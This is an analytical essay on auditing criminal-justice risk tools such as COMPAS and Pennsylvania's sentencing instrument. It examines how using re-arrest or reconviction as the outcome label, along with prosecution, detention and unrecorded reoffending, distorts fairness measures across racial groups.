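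Some prosecutors seem to deliberately correct for bias in arrests. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, studied North Carolina defendants whose criminal histories were just long enough to trigger mandatory prison. Prosecutors could avoid that sentence by reducing the charge. In 1995 Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to benefit from such reductions, but by 2019 they were more likely to. Arrests of the kind police typically initiate themselves drove the reversal. Shaffer (2023), in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, also found that some prosecutors in the state gave less weight to Black defendants' prior convictions, apparently to offset earlier bias.

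The correction is incomplete, though. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) surveyed 203 North Carolina prosecutors and linked their answers to about 506,000 cases. When police began wearing body cameras, racial disparities in incarceration fell by 14%, and changes in arrests explained little of the fall. About a quarter of the fall came from prosecutors learning how biased police had been, which implies that they had been underestimating the bias. Prosecutors also differ in how they affect the racial gap in incarceration. In a separate paper, Harrington and Shaffer (2026) estimate that a prosecutor one standard deviation below the average narrows the gap by 1.3 percentage points, or about 40%.

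These North Carolina results concern charge reductions and prison. A reduced charge usually still ends in a conviction, so the results matter most for labels that count only felonies or prison sentences. Light and Kim also found that where Californian prosecutors could charge resisting arrest as either a felony or a misdemeanour, they chose the felony for 81% of Black defendants, 79% of Hispanic defendants and 74% of white defendants. A label restricted to felony convictions would therefore reverse some of the narrowing in the all-offence figures.

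Charging practices can also pull in two directions at once. Clark (2026) found that prosecutors in Cook County, Illinois, added more secondary charges in felony cases against Black defendants, and that courts convicted Black defendants on a given secondary charge less often. Clark concludes that prosecutors stack weaker charges against Black defendants. But a label that counts any conviction needs only one charge to succeed. If a single charge has a 50% chance of conviction, two charges with independent chances of 35% give a 58% chance of at least one, so weaker charges could produce more positive labels. (Charges from the same arrest usually stand or fall together, which would shrink the difference.)

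The wider research is inconsistent. A Vera Institute of Justice review of 34 studies of prosecutors' decisions reports that more studies found harsher treatment of minority defendants than found the opposite, but that race did not always disadvantage Black and Latino people.

### Detention and guilty pleas

More than 90% of convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. A positive reconviction label therefore usually means that someone accepted a plea offer, without a judge or jury weighing the evidence at a trial. Someone who can't afford bail may accept because it gets them out of jail sooner, whether or not they committed the offence.

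Judges may detain people when the case against them is strong, so comparing detained and released defendants isn't enough to measure the effect of detention. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) avoided this problem by using the near-random assignment of judges, which Arnold and colleagues also used. If defendants assigned to strict bail judges are convicted more often than those assigned to lenient ones, detention is the likely cause.

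*Guilty until proven innocent* (American Economic Association, 2018) describes a study of more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Pretrial release lowered the chance of a guilty outcome by 14 percentage points and the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8, so pleas account for roughly three-quarters of the effect. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2016), which covers only Philadelphia, gives a smaller estimate. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 points from an average of 50%, and 5.3 of those points came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, entered diversion or had their charges dropped. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) describes research with a larger estimate, in which detention roughly doubled the odds of conviction, enough to turn a 50% chance into 67%.

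In at least some places, guilty pleas can't fully explain why detention leads to more convictions. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes* (Dominguez and Lazcano, 2025) found that detention raised the probability of conviction from 53% to 76% in Chile, where prosecutors have limited scope for plea bargaining. Perhaps defendants in custody find it harder to trace witnesses or work with a lawyer.

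None of these studies can determine how many of the extra convictions were of innocent people. Some were presumably of people who committed the offence but would have escaped conviction if released, and for them detention makes the label more accurate. But the studies do show that two people with identical evidence against them can get different labels because one was assigned a stricter bail judge.

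Whether this biases a comparison between groups depends on how often judges detain each group and how much detention raises each group's chance of conviction. Suppose judges detain 40% of Black defendants and 30% of others. If detention adds 14 points to everyone's chance of conviction, it raises *c* by 5.6 points for Black defendants and 4.2 points for others, a difference of only 1.4 points. But the effect of detention may differ between groups. *Distortion of Justice* found similar effects for Black and white defendants, but estimates for New York City in 2016, based on the assignment of judges, were 12 points for Black defendants and 33 points for everyone else. At the same detention rates, those effects would raise *c* by 4.8 points for Black defendants and 9.9 points for others, even though judges detained Black defendants more often. These calculations are rough because the estimates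 describe borderline defendants, whom some judges would detain and others would release.

A risk tool can itself add to the bias. If police re-arrest someone and a bail judge detains them partly because of a high risk score, that person becomes more likely to plead guilty. The score then helps produce the reconviction that seems to confirm it, and *c* is higher for people marked high risk than for people marked low risk.

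### Wrongful convictions

Courts also convict some innocent people, who then get positive labels under both re-arrest and reconviction. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (2022) counts 3,200 exonerations in a national registry. Black people make up 13.6% of the population but 53% of those exonerated, and the report estimates that innocent Black Americans are seven times as likely as white Americans to be falsely convicted of a serious crime. For murder and sexual assault, it attributes part of the disparity to investigations that turn more innocent Black people into suspects, so in these cases the courts passed on police mistakes. Black people also made up 60% of the 147 people exonerated in 2024, according to MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025).

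It would be wrong to use the figure of seven in an audit, because it compares false convictions per head of population. An auditor would need the share of each group's convictions that are false. A group with more convictions per head will have more false ones per head even if courts make mistakes at the same rate in every group. Exonerations are also a poor sample of the convictions that audits count. They come mainly from murder, sexual assault and drug cases, and few people have a reason to spend years overturning a guilty plea to shoplifting. An auditor also could not wait for exonerations to correct the data, since people exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison.

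### When the two biases cancel

Set false arrests and false convictions aside for a moment, and assume that *a* and *c* don't vary with the score. Let *V* be a group's true predictive value, the share of people marked high risk who reoffend. Then:

Predictive value for re-arrest = *aV*

Predictive value for reconviction = *acV*

Dividing group A's reconviction figure by group B's gives:

(*a*A × *c*A) / (*a*B × *c*B) × (*V*A / *V*B)

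The measured ratio equals the true ratio, *V*A / *V*B, only if *a* × *c* is the same in both groups. If the conviction probability *c* is equal but *a* is not, reconviction distorts the ratio by the same amount as re-arrest.

In the invented example of groups A and B, the predictive values for re-arrest were almost identical. If police catch 90% of the reoffenders in group A but only 70% of those in group B, dividing each group's predictive value for re-arrest by the proportion caught gives its true predictive value.

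| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (true value) | 70.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |
| Re-arrest | 63.6% | 62.9% | 1.01 |
| Reconviction, with *c* of 50% in A and 70% in B | 31.8% | 44.0% | 0.72 |
| Reconviction, with *c* of 70% in A and 50% in B | 44.5% | 31.4% | 1.42 |

A high-risk mark is much better evidence of reoffending in group B than in group A, and the re-arrest label hides this difference completely. With the original conviction probabilities, the reconviction label comes close to showing it. Multiplying the arrest and conviction probabilities gives 0.45 for group A and 0.49 for group B, so the courts have nearly undone the imbalance that the police created. If the conviction probabilities are reversed, the products are 0.63 and 0.35, and the audit wrongly finds that the mark is much better evidence in group A.

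Even the successful correction makes the label miss more reoffenders. Re-arrest misses 10% of group A's reoffenders and 30% of group B's, while reconviction misses 55% and 51%. The comparison between the groups improves because reconviction misses about half of the reoffenders in each, but each group's measured predictive value is further from the truth than it was under re-arrest.

Using convictions can also overcorrect for the bias in arrests. In this example, the two biases cancel when *c* in group A is 78% of *c* in group B, and reconviction gives a more accurate ratio than re-arrest when that figure is between about 60% and 100%. If courts convicted 35% of re-arrested people in group A and 70% in group B, the measured ratio would be 0.51, and the re-arrest label would be more accurate.

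The equal-product condition also makes the ratio of base rates correct, but not the false positive rates. If the hidden reoffenders are spread across scores as assumed, the true false positive rates are 36% in group A and 8% in group B, a ratio of more than 4. Both labels give a ratio of about 1.8 because each counts some people who did reoffend as negatives.

### A test against self-reported offending

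Testing whether the products are equal in real life requires data on offences, arrests and convictions for the same people. *Perpetuating Disadvantage* (Houlihan, 2024), a University of Maryland dissertation, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97), which repeatedly asked a large sample of young Americans about all three. The analysis covers ages 12 to 23. The table is based on the 4,209 arrests that white, Black and Hispanic respondents reported.

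| Share of arrests that led to | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prosecution | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| Conviction | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| A sentence of incarceration | 11% | 13% | 14% |

An arrest of a Black respondent was 68% as likely as an arrest of a white respondent to end in conviction, a much bigger gap than in California. The gap in *c* would be narrower because *c* is measured per person rather than per arrest. If each respondent had three arrests with independent outcomes, 75% of white respondents and 58% of Black respondents would have at least one conviction.

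Houlihan then compared respondents of the same age and sex who reported similar offending. In a given survey round, Black respondents had 1.66 times the odds of arrest that white respondents had. Their odds of conviction were 1.15 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is close to the 1.13 expected from multiplying 1.66 by 0.68. In this sample the lower conviction rate offset most of the excess in arrests, roughly as in the favourable version of groups A and B. But the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, Black respondents' odds of conviction could plausibly be anywhere from slightly lower than white respondents' to 40% higher.

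Hispanic respondents did not differ significantly from white respondents in their odds of arrest (odds ratio 1.05) or conviction (0.88). But the odds of incarceration were 1.55 times as high for Hispanic respondents as for white respondents, and 2.27 times as high for Black respondents. About half of the convictions of Black and Hispanic respondents led to incarceration, compared with 30% of those of white respondents. A label that requires a new jail or prison sentence would therefore bring back more disparity than the conviction stage had removed.

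The results change again when Houlihan adjusts for school enrolment and suspensions, friends' behaviour, prior record, place and family background. The odds for Black respondents relative to white respondents fall to 1.06 for arrest, which is no longer significant, and to 0.79 for conviction, which is significant and means that white respondents were more likely to be convicted. The simpler comparison is more relevant to an audit. If police catch more Black reoffenders because of where they live or how their schools treat them, the labels are still biased. But suspensions may partly reflect misconduct that respondents didn't admit to in the survey, in which case the simpler comparison exaggerates the disparity.

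As in Grunwald's study, differences in how honestly people reported their offending could bias the comparison. If Black respondents under-reported more, the true odds are lower than 1.66 for arrest and 1.15 for conviction, and the reconviction label may understate Black offending. The low conviction rate also doesn't prove that the arrests were weak, because cases involving offences against a person can collapse when a victim stops cooperating, and these made up 39% of the fully prosecuted cases against Black respondents and 19% of those against white respondents. Results may differ for people leaving prison, since the respondents were teenagers and young adults from the general population and juvenile courts handled about 39% of the prosecuted cases.

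### Why the answer is local

The same racial difference in *c* can reduce the bias in arrests for one type of offence and add to it for another. In California overall, an arrest of a Black person is 9% less likely to end in conviction than an arrest of a white person. If Black drug offenders are 1.3 times as likely as white ones to be arrested, as the smallest of Grunwald's gaps would suggest, the ratio of the products is 1.18, so the reconviction label is less distorted than the re-arrest label. If Black violent offenders are only 0.81 times as likely to be arrested, as the adjusted police records suggest for people who commit one offence, the ratio is 0.74 and the reconviction label is more distorted. These figures come from different places and populations, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish which label is less distorted for any real tool.

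Prosecution also varies widely between counties. Light and Kim's county tables imply that prosecutors in Los Angeles accepted 89% of resisting-arrest cases against white people and 87% of those against Black people. In San Francisco the difference was reversed, with prosecutors accepting 12% of cases against white people and 16% of those against Black people. (The tables aren't exact, since they show more accepted cases than arrests for white people in Tulare County.) *Arrested but Not Prosecuted* found that the racial gap at this stage differed between counties by a factor of nearly 100, but hardly changed when a county changed district attorneys.

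An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about reconviction from another jurisdiction applies locally, or that a label that reduced bias in a drug-heavy caseload will do the same for violent offences. Auditors can get *c* for each group and offence from local court files, along with detention rates and prosecutors' reasons for rejecting cases. A county where most rejected cases involved unlawful searches has a different problem from one where most involved frightened witnesses, even if *c* is the same in both.

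## What do real data show when both labels are used?

The US Sentencing Commission's *Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* (2016) reports both re-arrest and reconviction for the same 25,431 US citizens, who left federal prison or began probation in 2005. Over the next eight years, 49.3% had a new arrest, 31.7% had a new conviction and 24.6% went back to prison or jail.

Hunt and Dumville (2016) collected rap sheets from every state and left out minor traffic offences. They dated each reconviction by the arrest that led to it, so for each group, dividing the number of people reconvicted by the number re-arrested gives *c*.

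| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11,099 | 8,617 | 4,512 | 1,179 |
| Re-arrest | 41.7% | 59.1% | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Reconviction | 27.0% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 34.6% |
| Re-arrested people with a reconviction (*c*) | 65% | 64% | 64% | 70% |
| Re-arrest rate divided by white rate | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Reconviction rate divided by white rate | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

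Switching from re-arrest to reconviction hardly changes the ratio between the rates for Black and white offenders. The gap shrinks from 17 to 11 percentage points, but only because both rates fall by more than a third. An auditor who reported the gap in points rather than the ratio might therefore conclude that the reconviction label had removed much of the disparity.

Among re-arrested offenders, Black people were 98% as likely as white people to have a reconviction, a difference that could be due to chance. The corresponding figures per arrest were 91% in California and 68% in the national youth survey. Part of the contrast arises because the first figure counts people, while the other two count arrests.

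The label matters more for the two smaller groups. Hispanic offenders and offenders of other races have almost identical re-arrest rates, but their reconviction rates are more than three percentage points apart. An auditor comparing these groups would find a clear difference in base rates only with reconviction as the label.

If a hypothetical tool had a positive predictive value of 65% and a false negative rate of 35% for both Black and white offenders under the re-arrest label, this cohort's base rates imply false positive rates of 50% for Black offenders and 25% for white offenders. Under the reconviction label, if *c* doesn't vary with the score, the predictive values would be 41% and 42%, so the tool would still come close to predictive parity. The false positive rates would rise to 55% and 33%, narrowing the gap from 25 points to 22. In this cohort, then, a dispute like the one over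 COMPAS would look much the same under either label.

### Arrests that could never lead to a conviction

In the federal data, an arrest for breaking the terms of probation, parole or supervised release counts as a re-arrest. If the authorities then revoke the person's supervision, that doesn't count as a reconviction, because there was no formal prosecution. The values of *c* in the table therefore understate how often an arrest for a new crime led to a conviction.

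Counting supervision violations as re-arrests could also hide a racial difference. Suppose that supervision violations were the only arrests for 10% of the re-arrested white offenders and 20% of the re-arrested Black offenders. If those people no longer counted as re-arrested, the re-arrest rates would be 37.5% and 47.2%, a ratio of 1.26, and *c* would be 72% for white offenders and about 80% for Black offenders. Moving from arrests for new crimes to convictions would widen the relative disparity from 1.26 to 1.39. Hunt and Dumville's figures by race don't separate the two kinds of arrest, so they can't rule this out.

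Supervision violations are too common to ignore. Hunt and Dumville cite a study of people who began federal supervision in the same year, in which 24% had an arrest for a new crime within five years and another 13% had their supervision revoked. (That study left out most public order offences, which lowers the first figure.)

In their breakdown by offence, "other public order" offences were the most serious new arrest for about 1,940 people, but the most serious new conviction for only about 700. For assault, the figures were about 2,920 and 1,930. Supervision violations may explain some of the steeper fall for public order offences, but prosecutors may also drop more of these cases because they are minor.

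The mismatch is probably worse in audits with short follow-up windows. Among people released from prison, 58% of those re-arrested within five years were also reconvicted within that time, and the eight-year figure was 65%. The most common term of supervised release was three years, so for much of the eight-year follow-up most of the cohort could no longer be arrested for a violation. Someone whose only early arrest was for a missed drug test has a positive re-arrest label and a negative reconviction label. If that person is convicted of burglary in year six, both labels are then positive.

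The length of follow-up also affects how many cases each label counts. Among people who were ever re-arrested, the median time to the first new arrest was 21 months. Among those who were ever reconvicted, the median time to the arrest that led to the conviction was 30 months. A two-year window would therefore include more than half of the eventual re-arrests but fewer than half of the eventual reconvictions.

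### Does the chance of conviction rise with risk?

The simplest formulas for switching between re-arrest and reconviction labels assume that courts convict the same share of re-arrested people at every risk score. The federal data allow a partial test of this assumption because criminal history points can serve as a crude risk score. Federal offenders receive these points for past sentences, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission designed them partly to reflect the risk of reoffending.

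| Criminal history points | Re-arrest | Reconviction | Re-arrested people with a reconviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 58% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 31.9% | 61% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 38.9% | 66% |
| 7 | 71.1% | 46.2% | 65% |
| 8 | 74.0% | 52.0% | 70% |
| 9 | 76.1% | 53.3% | 70% |
| More than 10 | 81.5% | 61.4% | 75% |

The assumption fails in a way that makes a tool look better under the reconviction label. The conviction probability is 17 percentage points higher for people with the longest records than for people with no criminal history points. Among re-arrested people, 72% of those released before age 26 were reconvicted, compared with 55% of those released after 50. Risk tools commonly give points for both youth and a criminal record, so *c* probably rises with the score in many of them.

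Repeat arrests are one likely reason, since about a fifth of the re-arrested people had five or more new arrests. Access to diversion and prosecutors' treatment of long records may also contribute, but the published figures can't separate these explanations.

The points also determine a person's Criminal History Category, from I (zero or one point) to VI (13 or more). If category I is treated as low risk and the other five as high risk, the categories can be used as a risk tool and their error rates calculated. The middle column of the table below shows the results the reconviction label would have given if *c* had been the same in both risk groups.

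| | Re-arrest | Reconviction if *c* were constant | Actual reconviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 43% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 39% | 37% |

The constant-*c* formulas are off by two or three points, which is small compared with the 22-point fall in predictive value. An auditor with only one label could reasonably use them to roughly estimate a tool's overall performance. But an error of two or three points can matter when comparing groups, because the whole disparity between them may be no larger.

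Black offenders in the cohort had longer records than white offenders, with 39% in category I compared with 60% of white offenders. If conviction depended only on whether someone was in category I or above it, this difference would make *c* one or two points higher for Black offenders, but *c* is about one point lower for them. Re-arrested Black offenders may therefore have been slightly less likely to be convicted than white offenders with similar records. The difference in California is in the same direction. This inference is rough because two broad bands capture only part of the difference in records.

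Hunt and Dumville found that the racial gap in re-arrest is much smaller among people with long records. The gap between Black and white offenders is 17 percentage points overall but 5 points in criminal history category VI, where 82.4% of Black offenders and 77.1% of white offenders were re-arrested. They don't give the same breakdown for reconviction, so readers can't use their tables to calculate each race's error rates under both labels when criminal history category serves as a makeshift risk tool.

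The choice of label has a larger effect in a comparison of state and federal prisoners. Within five years of their release in 2005, state prisoners were 1.7 times as likely as federal prisoners to be re-arrested, but 2.1 times as likely to be reconvicted. Among those re-arrested, 72% of state prisoners and 58% of federal prisoners were reconvicted. This difference may arise because state prisoners had more arrests each, or because state and federal authorities differ in how often they arrest people for supervision violations.

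### How Pennsylvania changed its label

The change of label in Pennsylvania's sentencing tool comes closer to a direct test. The state's Commission on Sentencing used the same cohort of 131,055 people, sentenced between 2004 and 2006, for its 2018 and 2019 proposals, so it had the data to check scores against both labels for the same people.

Press accounts differ on which label the tool uses, partly because they describe different versions. They can also confuse the change in the criminal record data used to calculate the score with the change in the outcome the score predicts.

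| Version | Criminal record used in the score | Outcome the score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 proposal | Prior arrests | Arrests in Pennsylvania |
| April 2018 proposal | Prior convictions | Re-arrest, or a return to state prison for a technical violation |
| July 2019 proposal | Prior convictions | Re-arrest that results in a conviction |
| In force since July 2020 | Prior convictions | Re-arrest that results in a conviction |

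The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) used arrest data for both its risk scales and its recidivism rates. The Commission was already reanalysing the data to remove arrests dismissed by Pennsylvania's minor courts, which hold preliminary hearings and can dismiss a case before it reaches trial. The resulting label would have fallen between re-arrest and reconviction, because it excluded cases dismissed at that stage but kept those that failed later.

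Pacific Standard's *Can Racial Bias Ever Be Removed From Criminal Justice Algorithms?* (2018) reports that the Commission changed the score to count past convictions instead of past arrests, partly because the Defender Association of Philadelphia and other groups objected in 2017 that counting arrests would worsen racial bias. The article also says that the tool predicts re-arrest. That was correct in June 2018, when the Commission was holding hearings on its April proposal, but not for the tool that judges received two years later.

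The outcome changed next. This must have happened between April and November 2018, because the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing did not list the outcome among the differences between its November 2018 and July 2019 proposals. A press report from December 2018 fits this timing. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) attributes the change to public testimony that arrest is a poor guide to actual crime and reflects racial profiling by police. The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* gives a similar account.

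The new label also dropped technical violations, so comparing error rates from April 2018 with those from 2019 would not isolate the effect of requiring a conviction. The American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania had objected to counting these violations because someone could be counted as a recidivist for missing a curfew.

A later, smaller change concerned diversion programmes. The 2019 proposal counted a person as convicted if they entered any of three named programmes, including Accelerated Rehabilitative Disposition, which mainly serves people with little or no record. The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, which contain the rule in force, name only the other two. The wording allows for other programmes, so the omission may have no practical effect. If Accelerated Rehabilitative Disposition no longer counts as a conviction, *c* will fall mostly among people with low scores,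 and the tool will appear to separate recidivists from non-recidivists better.

Requiring a conviction can greatly lower the base rate for violent offences. In its April 2018 proposal, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported that 11% of offenders were re-arrested for a crime against a person within three years. By July 2019, with a conviction required, it put the recidivism rate for these crimes at slightly less than 5%. If the list of offences stayed the same, fewer than half of the people re-arrested for such a crime were convicted of one. Some of the rest may have pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

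The separate scale for crimes against a person had performed badly even when the label was re-arrest. According to Pacific Standard, only 18% of the people it marked high risk were re-arrested for such a crime. If the probability of conviction after re-arrest were 45% at every score, only about 8% would have been reconvicted. The Commission first stopped using the scale to identify high-risk people, then abandoned it in 2019, on the advice of a team at Carnegie Mellon University.

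### Error rates for Pennsylvania's tool

The error rates calculated earlier from the Commission's accuracy table, 23% for false negatives and 36% for false positives, come from splitting 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups. The tool has three categories, and under the rule in force about 18% of offenders are low risk, 78% typical and 4% high. The error rates therefore don't describe the categories that judges' cases fall into.

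The rates for the real high-risk category would be very different. About 34% of the people in the table were reconvicted. Even if everyone in the top 4% had been reconvicted, the tool would have marked only 12% of the recidivists as high risk, so the false negative rate would be at least 88%. The false positive rate could not exceed about 6%. The Commission had raised the threshold from 10 points to 12, which made a high-risk mark more accurate but cut the share of people who received one from about 16% to 4%.

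False positives also have a different meaning here than in Broward County. Judges see neither the score nor the category. A notice recommending that they seek additional information appears for both low-risk and high-risk people, so judges can't infer from it that a person is dangerous. The Commission also rejects any use of the tool to increase punishment. A wrong high-risk classification could still delay sentencing while someone prepares a report.

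The accuracy table has no breakdown by race. According to the Commission's findings in the Pennsylvania Code, the tool is about equally accurate across races, and the remaining difference favours Black offenders because the tool underestimates their risk. The findings include no figures. They list using convictions instead of arrests as one of the steps taken to reduce racial impact.

Whether the tool underestimates Black offenders' risk, and by how much, depends on the label. Suppose that at a certain score, 40% of Black offenders and 38% of white offenders had a reconviction. If *c* was 64% for Black offenders and 70% for white offenders, a gap like the one in California's arrest data, then about 63% and 54% had a re-arrest. The tool would underestimate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders' by two points using reconviction and by eight or nine using re-arrest. If police also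 catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the tool might underestimate Black offenders' relative risk of reoffending by less than it does with either label, or even overestimate it.

There is some reason to expect Black and white residents of Pennsylvania to have different probabilities of arrest. The Regulatory Review notes that Black residents are concentrated in Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which have many police officers, while white residents are more likely to live in rural counties that rely on the state police. The Commission removed county from the score because of such concerns, but a person's county still affects their label.

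A later study of Pennsylvania sentencing had a similar problem. *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania* (Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues, 2022) used 1.2 million cases from 2001 to 2019 to test whether the criminal record categories in the state's sentencing guidelines predict reconviction. For white offenders, the reconviction rate rose steadily across the first three of four proposed categories, but for Black offenders it hardly rose between the second and the third.

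Chen and colleagues warned that age or differences in the likelihood of arrest might explain the result for Black offenders. They used only reconviction, so they could not tell whether the pattern arose before or after arrest. With a re-arrest label as well, they could have checked whether re-arrest rates also level off. If re-arrest rates did not, the pattern would come from the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

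Their study also shows how much two reconviction labels can differ within one state. The study and the Commission's table both used a three-year window, but the average reconviction rate was 18.8% in the study and 34% in the table. The study counted cases instead of people, covered a longer period and included drink-driving cases, which the tool excludes. It also applied the three-year limit to the date of the new crime, while the tool's label applies it to the date of the new arrest. Unless an auditor reports such details, readers can't properly compare one "three-year reconviction rate" with another.

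Pennsylvania's tool is still in use. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing lists it on its website, and the 2026 text of the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still requires the Commission to adopt one. But most judges seem to ignore it. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties and found that they overwhelmingly disregarded its recommendations, and the Commission's early analysis found no effect on sentencing. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she suspects the participants knew more about risk tools than most judges.

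Because judges ignore the scores, the scores probably have little effect on the arrests and convictions later used to check them, which would make a new audit easier to interpret. The Commission could score a recent cohort, collect both re-arrests and reconvictions, and publish error rates by race for each label, using the tool's real categories.

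## What can an audit say about reoffending that nobody recorded?

An audit of Pennsylvania's tool that used both re-arrest and reconviction as labels would still miss everyone who reoffended without being arrested. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that researchers who study risk tools in the field rarely discuss this kind of distortion. An auditor can, however, calculate how many unrecorded reoffenders would be enough to overturn a finding. Auditors can also use national surveys to simulate the missing offences, and developers can look for inputs that predict arrest but not offending.

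### Limits on the true error rates

In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far a tool's measured error rates could be from its error rates for reoffending. Let *α* be the share of all people in a group who are hidden reoffenders. If 12 of every 100 white defendants reoffend without a new arrest, *α* is 0.12 for that group.

The method starts from two assumptions, which Fogliato and colleagues call implausible but use to simplify the algebra. The first is that police re-arrest only people who have reoffended, so every positive label is correct. The second is that everyone in one group who reoffends is re-arrested. In the COMPAS analysis this group is Black defendants, so *α* describes only white defendants.

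Correcting a hidden reoffender's label turns a false positive into a true positive, or a true negative into a false negative. Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the shares of the group in the four cells under the re-arrest label. Let *α*H be the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders marked high risk, and *α*L the share who are hidden reoffenders marked low risk. The true rates are then:

True FPR = (FP − *α*H) / (FP + TN − *α*)

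True FNR = (FN + *α*L) / (FN + TP + *α*)

True PPV = (TP + *α*H) / (TP + FP)

The auditor doesn't know how *α* divides between the two marks. Putting every hidden reoffender on one side of the cutoff, and then every one on the other, gives the furthest the true rates could go:

(FP − *α*) / (FP + TN − *α*) ≤ True FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − *α*)

FN / (FN + TP + *α*) ≤ True FNR ≤ (FN + *α*) / (FN + TP + *α*)

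PPV ≤ True PPV ≤ (TP + *α*) / (TP + FP)

These limits are exact as long as *α* is no larger than FP or TN.

In ProPublica's table for Broward County, the measured false negative rate for white defendants is 48%, because COMPAS had marked 461 of the 966 people with a new arrest as low risk. The table has 2,454 white defendants in total, so an *α* of 0.12 means 294 hidden reoffenders, which raises the number of reoffenders to 1,260. If COMPAS had marked all 294 high risk, the true rate would be 461 / 1,260, or 37%. If it had marked all 294 low risk, there would be 755 false negatives and the true rate would be 60%.

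### Would equal offending close the COMPAS gaps?

Fogliato and colleagues set the share of white defendants who reoffended without being re-arrested at 0.12 because that raises the white reoffending rate from 39% to 51%, the re-arrest rate for Black defendants. This implies that police caught 77% of white reoffenders and all Black ones. If unequal base rates fully explained COMPAS's unequal error rates, the error rates should converge once the base rates match.

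The table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

| How COMPAS marked the 294 hidden white reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 69 high risk, in line with white defendants who had no new arrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| 154 high risk, in line with white defendants who had a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
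| All high risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *White defendants, as measured* | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| *Black defendants, as measured* | 45% | 28% | 63% |

COMPAS does not have error rate balance in any row. However people are marked, the false positive rate is at least 15 percentage points lower for white defendants than for Black defendants, and the false negative rate is at least 8 points higher. COMPAS therefore doesn't satisfy every fairness measure even when base rates are equal, although equal base rates make it mathematically possible for a tool to do so.

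Most of the possible splits of hidden reoffenders between high and low risk widen the gaps that ProPublica found. The gap in false positive rates grows if COMPAS marked more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high risk. The gap in false negative rates grows if it marked fewer than 52% of them high risk. Between those figures both gaps grow, and no split narrows both. For the false negative gap to shrink, hidden reoffenders would need higher scores than the reoffenders police caught, which Fogliato and colleagues think unlikely.

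Predictive parity, the basis of Northpointe's defence, is easier to overturn. The predictive values match if COMPAS marked about 33 of the 294 high risk. If it marked many more, a high-risk mark is better evidence of reoffending for white defendants than for Black defendants. In the row with 154, the gap is 14 points, and COMPAS overstates the risk of the Black defendants it marks high risk relative to white ones.

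*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* rejects the base-rate defence, claiming that no evidence shows Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That claim is too strong for lethal violence, given the large racial gap in homicide deaths. But most new arrests in Broward County were not for violent crimes, so it is still reasonable for an audit there to test a scenario in which overall offending rates are equal across racial groups.

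The results change considerably if the second assumption is reversed, so that police caught every white reoffender but missed Black reoffenders amounting to 12% of Black defendants. Police would then have caught 81% of Black reoffenders, which matches the earlier estimate of the relative chance of arrest for people who commit one violent offence. If the hidden reoffenders had the same mix of marks as the recorded ones, the Black false positive rate would fall from 45% to 36%, and the gap with white defendants would shrink from 21 points to about 13. The gap in predictive value would grow to 18 points, in the opposite direction from the previous example.

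The calculation also works with hidden reoffenders in both groups, because each group's limits depend only on its own *α*. With 12% in each group, the Black false positive rate could be from 27% to 60%, which overlaps slightly with the white range of 5% to 29%. The two rates could be equal only if COMPAS had marked nearly all the hidden Black reoffenders high risk and nearly all the hidden white ones low risk. The false negative rates would then be about 23% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, so error rate balance would still fail.

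Without assumptions about who the hidden reoffenders are, some measures become almost uninformative. The AUC for white defendants is about 0.69 for re-arrest. For reoffending, it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 with an *α* of 0.05, and anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84 with an *α* of 0.12.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested two models they trained on the COMPAS data to have more equal error rates. Both could reach equal true error rates once *α* for white defendants exceeded 0.08. Neither COMPAS with a higher cutoff nor an unadjusted model could do so at any *α* up to 0.2.

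### How few hidden reoffenders can change a calibration result?

A common test of calibration fits a logistic regression that predicts re-arrest from the score and race. If race adds no significant information, people with the same score have similar re-arrest rates in both groups, and the tool passes. COMPAS passes when the outcome is re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues then relabelled some white defendants as reoffenders, concentrating them at the highest or lowest scores to find how high or low the race coefficient could go. COMPAS fails for some placements when *α* is 0.04 and may fail for all of them when *α* is 0.07.

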